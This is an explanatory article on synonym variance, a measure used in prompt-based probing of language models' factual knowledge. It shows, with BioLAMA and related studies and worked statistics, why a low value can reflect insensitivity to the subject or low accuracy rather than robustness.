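# Synonym variance in prompt-based probing, and why a low value may mean that a language model is insensitive

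## Probing a language model with prompts, and why testers reword them

Prompt-based probing tests what a language model knows. A tester gives the model a sentence or question to complete, compares the completion with the correct answer, and repeats this over hundreds or thousands of items to get a score. Because each item could be worded differently, careful testers repeat the test with different wordings and check how much the score changes. Synonym variance is one measure of this change. It is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy when testers replace words in the prompts with synonyms. *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) named the measure, using "The treatment for arthritis is [Y]" as its example sentence. People usually read a low value as a sign of robustness.

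### How a model fills a gap

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example "So long and thanks for". Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write a longer text, the model picks one token, adds it to the end and computes the probabilities again.

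A prompt is the text that a user supplies. A prompt phrased as a question tends to produce an answer because answers follow questions in the text that models learn from. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin". The model has no separate table of authors, so a tester has to use shifts in these probabilities to judge what it has learned about Darwin.

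Most current language models process text from left to right, but the first probes used an older design, the masked language model. They mainly used BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google and described in *BERT*. They trained it on a large collection of books and the English Wikipedia. They selected 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those behind a mask symbol, and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. A fill-in-the-blank test is almost the same task, so a tester can run one without further training.

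The raw material of such a test is a stored fact in three parts: a subject, a relation and an object. In (arthritis, treatment, ibuprofen), the subject is arthritis, the entity that the probe asks about, and the object is ibuprofen, a right answer. For each relation the tester writes a template, a fixed wording with a slot for the subject and a slot for the answer: "The treatment for [X] is [Y]". With "arthritis" in the first slot and a mask in the second, the sentence goes to the model. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, write the next step as

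ŷ = arg max P(y′ | x, t), over all y′ in V

Here x is the subject, t is the template, and V is the vocabulary, the list of words the model can choose from. The model's answer ŷ is the word with the highest probability in the gap, given the subject and the template. If ŷ matches the object, the tester counts the model as knowing the fact. The formula does not separate the effect of x on the probability from the effect of t.

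### LAMA, and what came after it

This form of the method goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). The paper's probe, LAMA (for "language model analysis"), consists of facts from several collections, written as sentences with a gap. The largest part drew on Wikidata, the public database of facts, and covered 41 relations, each with at most 1,000 facts and a single hand-written template. Every object was one token long. All the models ranked the same list of about 21,000 candidate words, because a model with a bigger vocabulary would otherwise have had a harder test.

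On the Wikidata part, the larger version of BERT ranked the right object first for 32.3% of the facts, averaged over relations, and among its top ten candidates in around 60% of cases. Individual items show why both figures might be useful. For "Adolphe Adam died in", the model ranked Paris first with a probability of about 0.61, far ahead of London at 0.03. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, it ranked Rome just ahead of the right answer, Florence, with a probability of about 0.17 for each.

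Plain accuracy, or Acc@1, is the share of test items that a model gets right with its first answer. Acc@k is more lenient, since it is the share of items for which a right answer is among the model's top k answers. (Petroni and colleagues write P@k, for precision at k.) The Conti item counts as wrong under Acc@1 and right under Acc@5. Acc@k suits medicine, where one disease often has several treatments. If a tester's list for arthritis holds ibuprofen, naproxen and methotrexate, a model passes the item under Acc@5 when any of the three is among its first five answers.

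Tests of factual knowledge have changed as newer models have largely replaced BERT for answering questions. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) traces the change to two results from 2020: one group showed that a model with some extra training could answer factual questions from its parameters alone, and another showed that a model could do this after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt. Today's chat models have also had instruction tuning, which is further training on many questions and instructions with suitable responses, so testers simply ask them questions. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, put 1,000 short factual questions to such models. One part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses questions that reflect what many users look up, accepts only answers that Wikipedia supports, and allows no web search. The arthritis probe becomes "What is the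 treatment for arthritis?", and a second model often grades the answer. Outsiders can't easily see a ranked list of candidates behind a free-form reply, so most of these tests report accuracy or something close to it.

### Why one wording is not enough

Petroni and colleagues found that for some relations an alternative template did better or worse, and they concluded that a LAMA score is a lower bound on a model's factual knowledge. A model may be trained on a fact in one kind of sentence and fail to produce it in another.

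Jiang and colleagues tried to raise the bound by finding better templates. One fact they tested was that Microsoft developed DirectX. Given "DirectX is developed by", BERT ranked Intel first and Microsoft second. Given "DirectX is created by", it narrowly ranked Microsoft first. They collected templates by searching Wikipedia for sentences that contain both the subject and the object, and by translating templates into German and back. Without any change to the models, choosing the best single template for each relation raised the smaller BERT's accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1% and the larger one's from 32.3% to 39.4%. Combining several templates raised the smaller model's accuracy to 39.6%.

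Those are averages, and scores on a single relation can vary much more. In *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?* (2022), Cao, Lin and colleagues wrote at least five equivalent templates for each of 32 relations. On the relation "languages spoken", the larger BERT scored 3.90% with one template and 65.44% with another. A tester who used only the first would have reported that the model knows almost nothing about which languages people speak.

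Current models know far more, but the wording of a question still affects their answers. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as known only if the model answered correctly across rewordings. They asked four questions about each fact, two about the object and two about the subject, with each pair in two phrasings, and drew eight responses to each question. To pass, a model had to get more than half of its gradable responses right on every question. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, could reproduce 95–98% of the facts when shown the original passage up to the missing words, but without intermediate reasoning they failed the four-question test on 25–33% of the facts. Part of that shortfall comes from the direction of the question rather than its phrasing, since models find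 it harder to go from object to subject. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) isolates phrasing somewhat better. It examines how 31 models respond to prompts that contradict what they memorized in training, and reports that the phrasing of the question can substantially alter how far a model relies on its memory.

### Three things a tester can reword

"Rewording the prompt" covers three different operations, and a model can be steady under one and erratic under another.

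| What changes | The arthritis probe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The treatment for arthritis is [Y]. |
| The subject's name | The treatment for joint inflammation is [Y]. |
| The template | The standard treatment for patients with arthritis is a drug such as [Y]. |
| The instruction around a question | "What is the treatment for arthritis?", with "Reply with the name of one drug" in place of "Answer briefly" |

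Changing the subject's name tests whether a model connects two names with the same thing. Cao and colleagues found that BERT often did not. It completed "The capital of the U.S. is" with Washington, but switched to Chicago when "America" replaced "the U.S." They gathered up to five names for each subject and counted the items on which a model's answer stayed the same under all of them. The average was below 40% for each of their four models. *ColdDDI* (2026), a recent test of whether models can predict drug interactions, applies the same idea by replacing both drug names with synonyms from the DrugBank database. A model that has learned what a drug is should barely change its prediction. A large drop in performance would suggest that the model had memorized an answer tied to the standard name.

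A new template keeps the subject and changes the sentence around it. The tester has to make sure that the new sentence has the same meaning, which can be difficult. Sung and colleagues use "The most widely used drug for preventing arthritis is [Y]" for a relation called "may treat", but preventing a disease and treating it can call for different drugs. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) were more careful than most about this in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. Experts wrote or corrected 328 templates for 38 relations, and graduate students then judged a sample of them, agreeing in 95.5% of cases that two templates were paraphrases. Even with these templates, the larger BERT gave the same answer to both members of a pair only 61.1% of the time.

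The instruction, which came in with chat models, tells the model what form the reply should take and may include a worked example or a list of options. None of this changes the correct answer. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, altered the text around the question in multiple-choice tests and checked whether standard methods still gave the same results about which answers a model knows. With one method on the model Mistral-7B, the results before and after the change overlapped at 0.74 when a few extra spaces were added (1 would be perfect overlap) and at only 0.40 when the options were shuffled. Adding one worked example gave an overlap of 0.97, yet the model gave the same answer to just 68% of the questions that the method counted as known both times.

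### Putting a number on the movement

Suppose a tester has a set of a few hundred diseases and their treatments, and tests a language model on the whole set five times, using a different name for each disease each time. "Arthritis" appears as "joint inflammation" in one run and under other names in the rest. The model's accuracies in the five runs are 37%, 39%, 40%, 41% and 43%.

The standard deviation says how far such figures typically lie from their average. The average here is 40. The five runs differ from it by −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3 points. Squaring these differences gives 9, 1, 0, 1 and 9, which add up to 20, and dividing by the five runs gives 4. The square root of 4 is 2, so the standard deviation is 2 percentage points. (Some software divides by one less than the number of runs, which would make it about 2.2.) In symbols, for n runs with accuracies a₁ to aₙ and average ā:

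σ = √( [ (a₁ − ā)² + … + (aₙ − ā)² ] / n )

The same calculation works for any of the three kinds of rewording, and with Acc@5 as well as plain accuracy. When Cao and colleagues applied it to templates, the larger BERT had a standard deviation of 8.75 points, averaged over relations. A standard deviation that large shows that the score depends heavily on a choice of words that ought not to matter.

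*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), which itself rewords medical questions with synonyms, cites an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stayed close to their normal accuracy when single words were misspelled or replaced with synonyms. The models may have understood the questions in either wording, but a method that ignores the subject of a question would also keep a steady score. Elazar and colleagues tested such a method, a rule that always gives the most common object for the relation. Asked about treatments, it would name the same drug for arthritis, joint inflammation and malaria. The rule was right 23.1% of the time, against 48.1% for the larger BERT, and its answers agreed with each other across templates 100% of the time. No choice of synonyms could change its score.

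## How synonym variance was defined, and what it first showed

In 2021, Sung and colleagues asked whether a language model trained on medical papers could serve as a biomedical knowledge base, which is a database of facts about drugs, diseases and genes. The model would have to give correct answers, and a user who typed "influenza" should get the same answer as one who typed "flu". Synonym variance was the team's measure of how much the choice of name matters.

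### The BioLAMA test set

The team built BioLAMA, a medical counterpart to LAMA. It holds about 49,000 facts covering 36 relations, drawn from three sources. The Comparative Toxicogenomics Database (CTD) records how chemicals, genes and diseases are connected. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) is a large collection of medical vocabularies. The third, Wikidata, supplied five of the relations, including the symptoms of a disease and the drugs that treat it.

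LAMA allowed only one-token answers. Few medical terms are that short, so BioLAMA accepts longer answers, and its software lets a model fill up to ten masks in a row. The project's code page, dmis-lab's *BioLAMA* (2022), lists a model's answers to the prompt "hepatocellular carcinoma has symptoms such as [Y]" (hepatocellular carcinoma is a liver cancer). The top three, in order, were "jaundice", "abdominal pain" and "jaundice and ascites" (ascites is fluid in the abdomen). Seven of the top ten contained the word "jaundice".

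Some answers recur often in medical databases. If a third of the diseases in a test had pain among their listed symptoms, a model could score 33% by answering "pain" every time. Sung and colleagues therefore undersampled the frequent answers, keeping only some of the facts that had them. This reduces what a model can gain by guessing but can't eliminate it.

### The four systems

Three of the systems were masked language models of similar design. BERT is general-purpose, and BioBERT is BERT with further training on biomedical papers. Bio-LM, from researchers at Facebook, was also trained on biomedical papers, but its vocabulary was built from them too, so it can split many medical terms into fewer pieces.

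The fourth system, BEST (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2016), is a search tool that the team used to represent the older approach of extracting facts directly from documents. It searches abstracts from PubMed, the main database of medical papers, and returns a ranked list of drugs, genes or diseases that appear in the same abstracts as the user's search words. For "chronic myeloid leukemia", eight of its top ten drugs had US approval for that disease.

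The team wrote a prompt template for each relation by hand, and then tried a method called OptiPrompt, which replaces the template's words with strings of numbers like those a language model turns every word into. OptiPrompt starts from the numbers for the hand-written template and uses a separate set of training facts to adjust them, without changing the model, so that the model gives more right answers. A prompt trained this way can pick up which answers are common for a relation, as well as a better way of asking for them.

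### Low accuracy and repeated answers

Bio-LM with trained prompts had the best average result, with an Acc@5 of 18.51% and an Acc@1 of 7.28%. Both figures average the three sources with equal weight. On Wikidata alone, its Acc@5 was 25.15%, so its average on the other two sources was about 15%. The scores that dmis-lab published for the five Wikidata relations vary even more.

| Wikidata relation | Bio-LM's Acc@5, hand-written template | Bio-LM's Acc@5, trained prompt |
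|---|---|---|
| Condition that a drug treats | 21.11% | 24.94% |
| Drug that treats a condition | 39.75% | 39.57% |
| Genetic association | 11.43% | 9.21% |
| Therapeutic area | 19.47% | 18.58% |
| Symptoms | 37.85% | 33.43% |
| Average | 25.92% | 25.15% |

On this source, training the prompts did not help overall. It improved only one of the five relations.

Sung and colleagues also computed a majority-answer baseline, the accuracy of always giving a relation's most common answer. On two of the three sources, Bio-LM's Acc@1 was below this baseline, even though the team had undersampled the frequent answers. Part of the shortfall may come from incomplete answer lists. *Rewire-then-Probe* (2022) introduced a later medical test set, reached 28% Acc@10 on it, and had experts check the answers. Their judgments suggested that the score was too low, because UMLS leaves out some true facts and scoring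 against it marks some right answers wrong.

The models' answers were more revealing than their scores. In the examples Sung and colleagues printed, the models kept giving "pain" and "headache" as symptoms, whichever disease the prompt named. For a CTD relation whose answers are genes, they likewise kept giving ESR1, the gene for an estrogen receptor. In *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024) noticed that ESR1 always came first in these CTD examples, followed by another gene, NR1I2.

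Pain and headache are symptoms of many diseases, so a model with extensive medical knowledge would also give them often as answers. Shaier and colleagues found evidence that knowledge did not fully explain the repetition. They tested 16 models on the same facts about people's births and deaths, once with prompts from a fixed template and once with ordinary sentences from Wikipedia. The models repeated answers more often with the template. Across the data sets, models that repeated answers less often did much better.

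### How the team calculated synonym variance

The calculation uses the standard deviation from the previous section, applied to changes in the subject's name:

1. Take the test set and replace each subject with one of its synonyms, chosen at random. Leave the template and the list of right answers alone.
2. Do this ten times, to get ten copies of the test set.
3. Run the system on each copy and record its Acc@5.
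4. Calculate the standard deviation of the ten scores.

Names are drawn separately for each subject, so each copy mixes common names with rare ones and everyday names with technical ones, and no copy contains only hard names. The term "synonym variance" is slightly misleading because the measure is a standard deviation, and "variance" in statistics usually means the square of that.

### The result for BERT

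All three language models had a lower synonym variance than BEST, and BERT had the lowest of all. Judged by synonym variance alone, BERT would be the best at handling medical synonyms, even though it was the only one of the three models without special medical training.

The team had also measured prompt bias, which compares a model's answers to a prompt that names the subject with its answers when the subject is masked. BERT had the highest prompt bias. Its answers to "Flu has symptoms such as [Y]" were close to those it gave when the disease was masked.

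Sung and colleagues gave two possible explanations for a low synonym variance. The model may recognize that two names refer to the same disease and answer the same way for both, as a knowledge base should. Or the disease name may have little effect on the model's answers, so replacing it with a synonym changes little. They concluded that BERT's value was low for the second reason, because BERT was insensitive to the subject. BERT's low accuracy may also have contributed, since a score close to zero cannot vary much. Shaier and colleagues, who reused the Wikidata part of BioLAMA with a different scoring method, found that the smaller BERT had a right answer in its top five only about 3.4% of the time.

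The paper's conclusion about BERT is easier to accept than its favorable assessment of BioBERT and Bio-LM. Their synonym variances were between BERT's and BEST's, and they could be lower than BEST's either because the models recognized the synonyms or because they were insensitive to the subject. The paper's abstract reports that most predictions were highly correlated with the template alone, and it does not limit this finding to BERT. Reliance on the template probably explains some of the two medical models' consistency too.

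The published material makes it hard to take the comparison further. The paper shows the synonym variances only in a chart and doesn't specify whether the models had hand-written or trained prompts for that test. The code page gives commands for running both kinds of prompt and for BEST, but none for synonym variance.

### Why a search tool varies more

BEST's higher variance follows from how it works. According to Lee and colleagues, the tool looks up the abstracts that contain the words of the query, finds the drugs, genes and other entities in them, and gives each entity e a score for the query q:

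S(e, q) = sum of S(d, q) over all abstracts d that contain both q and e

The score of an abstract is the product of four numbers. The first measures how well the abstract matches the words of the query. The second is lower for abstracts that mention many entities. The third is higher for journals with a high impact factor, and the fourth halves every two years after publication, down to a minimum.

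Changing the disease's name changes the abstracts over which BEST adds up the scores. Suppose that 5,000 abstracts mention both "arthritis" and ibuprofen, but only 40 mention both "joint inflammation" and ibuprofen. Searching for "joint inflammation" then gives ibuprofen a much lower total. The ranking would stay the same if every drug's total fell by the same proportion, but when there are few abstracts, a few papers on an unusual treatment can push it into the top five.

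The age of a name can also matter. When Lee and colleagues limited the search for "chronic myeloid leukemia" to papers published up to 2000, the top drug was busulfan, a chemotherapy drug approved in 1954. With papers up to 2005, it was imatinib, introduced in 2001. Searching for an older name for the same disease, such as "chronic granulocytic leukemia", would return a larger share of old abstracts and probably rank busulfan higher.

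BEST does recognize synonyms in its answers. Its dictionary groups the different names of a drug, so an abstract about Gleevec, a brand name, counts towards imatinib. Lee and colleagues describe no such step for the words the user types. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018) seem to have worked around this when they used BEST to study mutations in *Deep learning of mutation-gene-drug relations from the literature*. If a paper called a mutation "Val600Glu", they changed the name to "V600E", the most common form, before searching.

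*Counting Clues* (2025) gives an example of how much one name can matter to a method of this type. Its method answers multiple-choice medical questions by counting how often phrases from the question appear near each option in a large collection of text. In one question, the patient had a "throbbing headache", a phrase that never appeared near the right answer, "hypertensive emergency", and the method ranked that answer fourth. When the count also included "pulsatile headache", "pounding headache" and "vascular headache", the right answer ranked first.

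BEST has to use the subject's name because it searches for it. A language model is instead trained on millions of sentences, and two names that appear in similar sentences can come to have similar effects on the words it predicts. This is a good reason to expect a capable language model to have lower synonym variance than BEST. But comparing the two can't show that this is why its variance is lower, because a language model can also fill the gap from the template alone, without using the name.

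### Later versions of the test

Yao, Cao and colleagues (2022) argued in *Context Variance Evaluation of Pretrained Language Models for Prompt-based Biomedical Knowledge Probing* that Acc@k was an unreliable measure for BioLAMA. Two of their reasons were that results change with the name used for the subject, such as COVID-19 or SARS-CoV-2, and that a medical question can have many right answers. UMLS, for example, lists 474 symptoms for asthma, many of them rare.

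They proposed putting text from a medical record or paper before the prompt and extending it piece by piece, with one new symptom in each piece. When the new symptom was a correct one for the disease, they checked how the rank of the tested answer changed. They labeled a rise "understand", a fall "misunderstand", and no change "confuse". This measure is not interchangeable with synonym variance, because adding a symptom gives the model new information and substituting a synonym does not. Still, an answer whose rank doesn't change counts against a model under this scheme, whereas it helps it get a low synonym variance.

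Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, applied the synonym test to newer models, including GPT-4o-mini. They took 14,672 facts from Wikidata and alternative names from Wikipedia's redirect pages, such as the one that forwards a reader from "NYT" to *The New York Times*. They asked 13 models pairs of questions that differed only in the subject's name, and checked whether the two answers were both right, both wrong, or one of each.

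Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, identified David Guetta as a DJ but Jack Back, a pseudonym of the same musician, as an actor. It also made the opposite error, giving the wrong sport for José García Castro but the right one, soccer, for his other name, Pepillo II. Across the 13 models, small spelling differences changed answers between right and wrong least often, and initials such as "NYT" were especially difficult.

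Nishida and colleagues kept pairs with two right answers separate from pairs with two wrong ones, because stability means something different in each case. They also compared accuracy with how often each name appeared in the training text. Models did better on common names, and they also tended to do better when the person or thing was common under its other names. This suggests that models can partly use what they learn under one name when asked about another. It is better evidence that models know synonyms than a score that stays steady across synonyms, since a model that answered from the template alone would show neither pattern.

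The original interpretation is still in use. *ColdDDI* makes up to three synonym versions of each drug-interaction question and treats steady predictions across them as a sign that a model encodes knowledge of the drugs.

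## What the standard deviation can and cannot register

A tester computes synonym variance by reducing several thousand answers to ten accuracies, and those to one number. The model's accuracy, the size of the test set, and how the tester matches synonyms to items all affect how large that number can get. Any of these can produce a low value in a model that handles synonyms badly.

### When each item gets its own synonym

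If the disease in one test item, arthritis, has ten names and the model answers correctly under six of them, a name chosen at random gives a right answer with probability 0.6. In any one copy of the test set, the item adds 1 to the total if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If pᵢ is the share of names under which the model answers item i correctly, the variance (squared standard deviation) of the item's score is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). For arthritis, that is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The variance is zero when the model is right under every name or wrong under every name, and peaks at 0.25 when the model is right under half of them.

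The accuracy A of a copy is the total over all N items, divided by N. If the tester chooses each item's name independently of the others, the variances of the items add up, and dividing the total by N divides its variance by N²:

Var(A) = (1/N²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Synonym variance is an estimate of the square root of this.

A tester rarely knows the individual pᵢ, but their average is just the model's average accuracy, Ā, and that is enough for an upper limit. The sum Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) equals Σ pᵢ − Σ pᵢ². The first part is NĀ. The second part is at least NĀ², because the average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of their average. It follows that

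σ ≤ √( Ā(1 − Ā) / N )

The standard deviation reaches this maximum only if every item has the same pᵢ. In that case, no disease is easier than any other, and which ones the model gets right depends only on the choice of name.

BioLAMA has 24,526 test items across 36 relations, or about 681 per relation. The ceiling for a test set of that size is as follows.

| Average accuracy | Highest possible standard deviation |
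|---|---|
| 1% | 0.38 points |
| 3% | 0.65 points |
| 12% | 1.25 points |
| 50% | 1.92 points |
| 97% | 0.65 points |

With hand-written templates, BERT's Acc@5 was about 3% and BEST's was about 12%. With independent draws, BERT's standard deviation on a typical relation therefore could not have exceeded 0.65 points, however badly it handled synonyms. The limit for BEST was almost twice as high. BioBERT's Acc@5 with hand-written templates was 0.00% on 11 relations. Unless some synonym works where the standard name fails, its accuracy on those relations will be zero in all ten copies, and so will its standard deviation.

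The ceiling also depends on the size of the test set. Making the set four times as large halves the ceiling without changing the model. Ten copies give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, typically off by about a quarter, so small differences between models may be noise.

The ceiling formula is safer as a guide to how the measure behaves than as a correction to the published synonym variances, because it assumes independent draws. The description by Sung and colleagues suggests that the draws were independent, but there is no script from dmis-lab to confirm it. The published chart gives some reason to doubt it, since its scale runs from 0 to 6. If the unit is the percentage point, independent draws within a relation can't produce values above about 3.1, which is the ceiling at 50% accuracy for BioLAMA's smallest relation, with 258 test items.

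### When one rewording covers every item

Changing the template is different, because every item gets the new wording at once. A template that suits the model badly lowers its accuracy on many items together, and the errors no longer average out. The formula for the variance then needs an extra term for every pair of items:

Var(A) = (1/N²) [ Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + Σ Cov(i, j) ], with the second sum over all pairs i ≠ j

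The covariance Cov(i, j) is positive if the model tends to get items i and j right under the same wordings. There are N(N − 1) such terms, and their sum is divided by N², so their effect does not fade as the test set grows.

Even very weak correlations between items can raise the standard deviation substantially. Suppose a test has 681 items, and the model gets each of them right under 40% of wordings. If the items are independent, the standard deviation is 1.9 points. If the correlation between any two items is 0.01, it rises to 5.2 points, and it would still be 4.9 points with a million items. When items can be correlated, the only general upper limit is √(Ā(1 − Ā)), which the standard deviation reaches if, under each wording, the model gets either every item right or every item wrong. At 3% accuracy, that limit is 17 points.

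Cao and colleagues, for example, measured a standard deviation of 8.75 points across templates for the larger BERT. With independent draws, a standard deviation that large would be possible only for a relation with fewer than 33 facts, and relations in LAMA have up to 1,000. The other three models had standard deviations between 8.35 and 9.07 points. On "languages spoken", where BERT's score also varied widely, another model, BART, ranged from 0.22% to 71.94%. The best and worst templates differed by more than 10 points on over 70% of the relations. On 31 of the 32 relations, the ranking of the four models depended on the template.

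Synonym variance and the spread across templates are on different scales. If the standard deviation were 1 point across synonyms and 9 across templates, much of the gap could come from drawing the names separately, so the figures would not show that the model handles new names nine times better than new sentences.

It isn't always obvious which formula applies. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, introduced the BELIEF benchmark and its data set, MyriadLAMA, which expands LAMA to 100 templates per relation and an average of 2.47 names per subject. In each of 50,000 runs, they picked one prompt at random for each of 24,643 questions and computed the accuracy. The larger BERT had an average accuracy of 11.02% and a standard deviation of 2.20 points. If each question had drawn its prompt independently, the standard deviation could have been at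 most 0.20 points. The reported figure is eleven times that, so the errors must have been correlated across questions, probably because all the questions about a relation shared a template within each run.

On MyriadLAMA, the larger BERT's accuracy varied more with the template than with the subject's name. It ranged from 0.07% with the worst template for each relation to 37.28% with the best. When only the subjects' names varied, it ranged from 7.14% to 15.54%.

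### Gains and losses that cancel

A model could take a 100-item test in two wordings and get only items 1 to 50 right with the first and only items 51 to 100 right with the second. Its accuracy would be 50% both times, so the standard deviation would be zero even though the result changed on every item.

*TIVS* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, writes this as an identity. For M questions, with accuracy A before a change and A′ after it,

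M(A′ − A) = gains − losses

where gains are answers that went from wrong to right, and losses are answers that went from right to wrong. Accuracy depends only on the difference between the two. On yes-or-no questions, the number of answers that changed is their sum.

When each item draws its own synonym, cancellation on a large scale is the normal outcome. The chance that item i is right in one copy and wrong in another, or the reverse, is 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Averaging this over the items and substituting the formula for the variance gives the expected share of items whose result differs between two copies:

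F = 2Nσ²

For a relation with 681 items, a standard deviation of 1.25 points means that about 21% of the items switch between right and wrong from one copy to the next. The five made-up accuracies in the first section, from 37% to 43%, had a standard deviation of 2 points. If that test covered 600 diseases and the draws were independent, 48% of the diseases would switch between any two runs. Two points would also be the highest possible standard deviation at that accuracy, yet most readers would probably call those five scores steady.

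If names are drawn independently for each fact in a relation with 1,000 facts, the standard deviation of accuracy cannot exceed 1.6 points, even if most predictions change with the subject's name, as Cao and colleagues found. This helps explain how a model can have a small accuracy spread and still give unstable answers.

The same thing happens with much newer models. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (*Same Question, Different Answers*, 2026) tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. They had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases, discarded those that shared too many words with the original, and used two automatic checks to remove any that changed the meaning. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed in 92–98% of cases that both versions asked the same thing. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling could not account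 for the changes in their answers.

The team compared each model's result on the original question with its most common result across the wordings. Accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the factual test SimpleQA rose from 38.3% to 38.4%, while its result changed on 13.94% of the questions. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model, did not change at all on the TruthfulQA test, while its result changed on 23.12% of the questions.

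Faghih and colleagues attribute this to offsetting errors, which probably explain most of it but not all. They graded answers on the factual tests as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a model also counted as changing if it answered one wording incorrectly and declined to answer another. An even smaller model, Qwen-3 0.6B, scored 0.0% on SimpleQA with both the original questions and the paraphrases, yet its grade changed on 9.13% of the questions. Because it had hardly any right answers to gain or lose, nearly all of those changes must have been between wrong answers and refusals.

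Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, avoided this problem by looking only at correctness. They put a long string of nonsense words before each question and left the question itself unchanged. Because they sampled answers at random, they asked each question 20 times with the extra text and 20 times without, then subtracted the change expected from chance. On the test MMLU-Pro, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy stayed at 78.0% because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Its probability of answering an individual question correctly shifted by 4.3 points on average, and fell by 19.7 points on the tenth of questions that suffered most.

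### Comparing answers item by item

Cancellation disappears if the tester compares answers before averaging. The usual measure is item-level agreement, the share of items on which the model gives the same answer under different wordings. With more than two wordings, a tester can count matching pairs. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) gives the formula for an item i with V wordings:

Pᵢ = [ Σ nᵢ꜀(nᵢ꜀ − 1) ] / [ V(V − 1) ]

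Here nᵢ꜀ is the number of wordings under which the model gave answer c, and the sum runs over all distinct answers. Suppose a model is asked for a symptom of influenza ten times, each time with a different name for the disease, and answers "fever" seven times and "pain" three times. Then Pᵢ is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9), or 0.53. A 9–1 split would give 0.80 and a 5–5 split 0.44. The average of Pᵢ over all items is the model's agreement score.

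Agreement also registers changes from one wrong answer to another. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) objected in *POSIX* that variation in accuracy ignores what a model does when it is wrong. One model might give the same wrong answer to every version of a question, and another might give a different wrong answer each time. Both score zero on that question under every wording, so neither adds anything to the accuracy spread, but the second is more sensitive to the wording. This matters more for weaker models. When a model has a right answer in its top five for only 3% of items, the accuracy spread contains almost no information about the other 97%.

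Agreement can also be too strict a measure. If a model recommends ibuprofen for arthritis and naproxen for joint inflammation, its answer has changed, but both answers are right. For relations with many right answers, a tester might want to count such pairs separately.

Chatterjee and colleagues proposed an index that uses probabilities as well as answers. For a set of n prompts with the same intent, let xᵢ be a prompt and yⱼ the model's response to prompt xⱼ. Their measure is

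ψ = 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) · | log( P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ) ) |

where Lⱼ is the length of the response in tokens. In words, the tester takes the response to one prompt, checks how much more or less probable it becomes under another prompt, and averages over all the pairs. Suppose there are two prompts and the model answers "pain" to both, with a probability of 0.50 the first time and 0.25 the second. Accuracy and agreement register no change. The index is log 2, or about 0.69, because the probability halved.

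The index doesn't require a list of right answers, so low accuracy doesn't limit it as it does synonym variance. On multiple-choice questions, the open model Llama-2-7b scored 0.083 for spelling errors, 0.160 for paraphrases and 1.12 for template changes.

BELIEF reports both the accuracy spread and the agreement score, which sometimes support opposite conclusions. Zhao and colleagues compared the open model Llama2-7B with an instruction-tuned version of it. They tested each model with no worked examples in the prompt and with three kinds of worked example.

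| Worked examples in the prompt | Standard deviation, original → tuned | Agreement, original → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.99 → 2.53 points | 12.7% → 11.5% |
| Four, from any relation | 2.70 → 2.29 points | 23.1% → 21.3% |
| Four, from the same relation | 1.50 → 0.92 points | 37.5% → 33.4% |
| Four, with the same template | 0.36 → 0.50 points | 41.6% → 36.9% |

In three of the four settings, tuning lowered the standard deviation of the model's accuracy but made its answers less consistent. A tester who looked only at the standard deviation would have recorded an improvement. When the prompt had no examples, the format of the answers may explain part of the difference, since the original model gave one-word answers less than half of the time. That explanation doesn't apply to the tests with examples from the same relation, where both versions gave one-word answers more than 90% of the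 time and the standard deviation and consistency still disagreed.

Like the standard deviation, agreement can't expose a model that always gives the same answer, such as the most-common-object rule that Elazar and colleagues tested. *Flip-Flop Consistency* therefore also reports a measure of correctness. The index from *POSIX* has the same limitation, because a model that ignores the reworded part of a prompt will assign the same probabilities whatever the wording.

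### The two ends of the scale

The factor Ā(1 − Ā) is the same at 97% accuracy as at 3%. A model that gets almost everything right has few answers that a rewording could change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Faghih and colleagues saw this pattern when they compared the share of questions that a model got right under every wording with the share it got right under at least one. The gap was widest for models of intermediate ability.

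One simple remedy is to divide the standard deviation by √(Ā(1 − Ā)), where Ā is the mean accuracy. ALBERT-base, a compact relative of BERT, had the lowest standard deviation of the five masked language models that Zhao and colleagues tested, at 1.31 points against 2.20 for the larger BERT. It also had the lowest accuracy, at 3.62% against 11.02%. After the division, both models come out at 0.070, so ALBERT-base no longer looks more stable.

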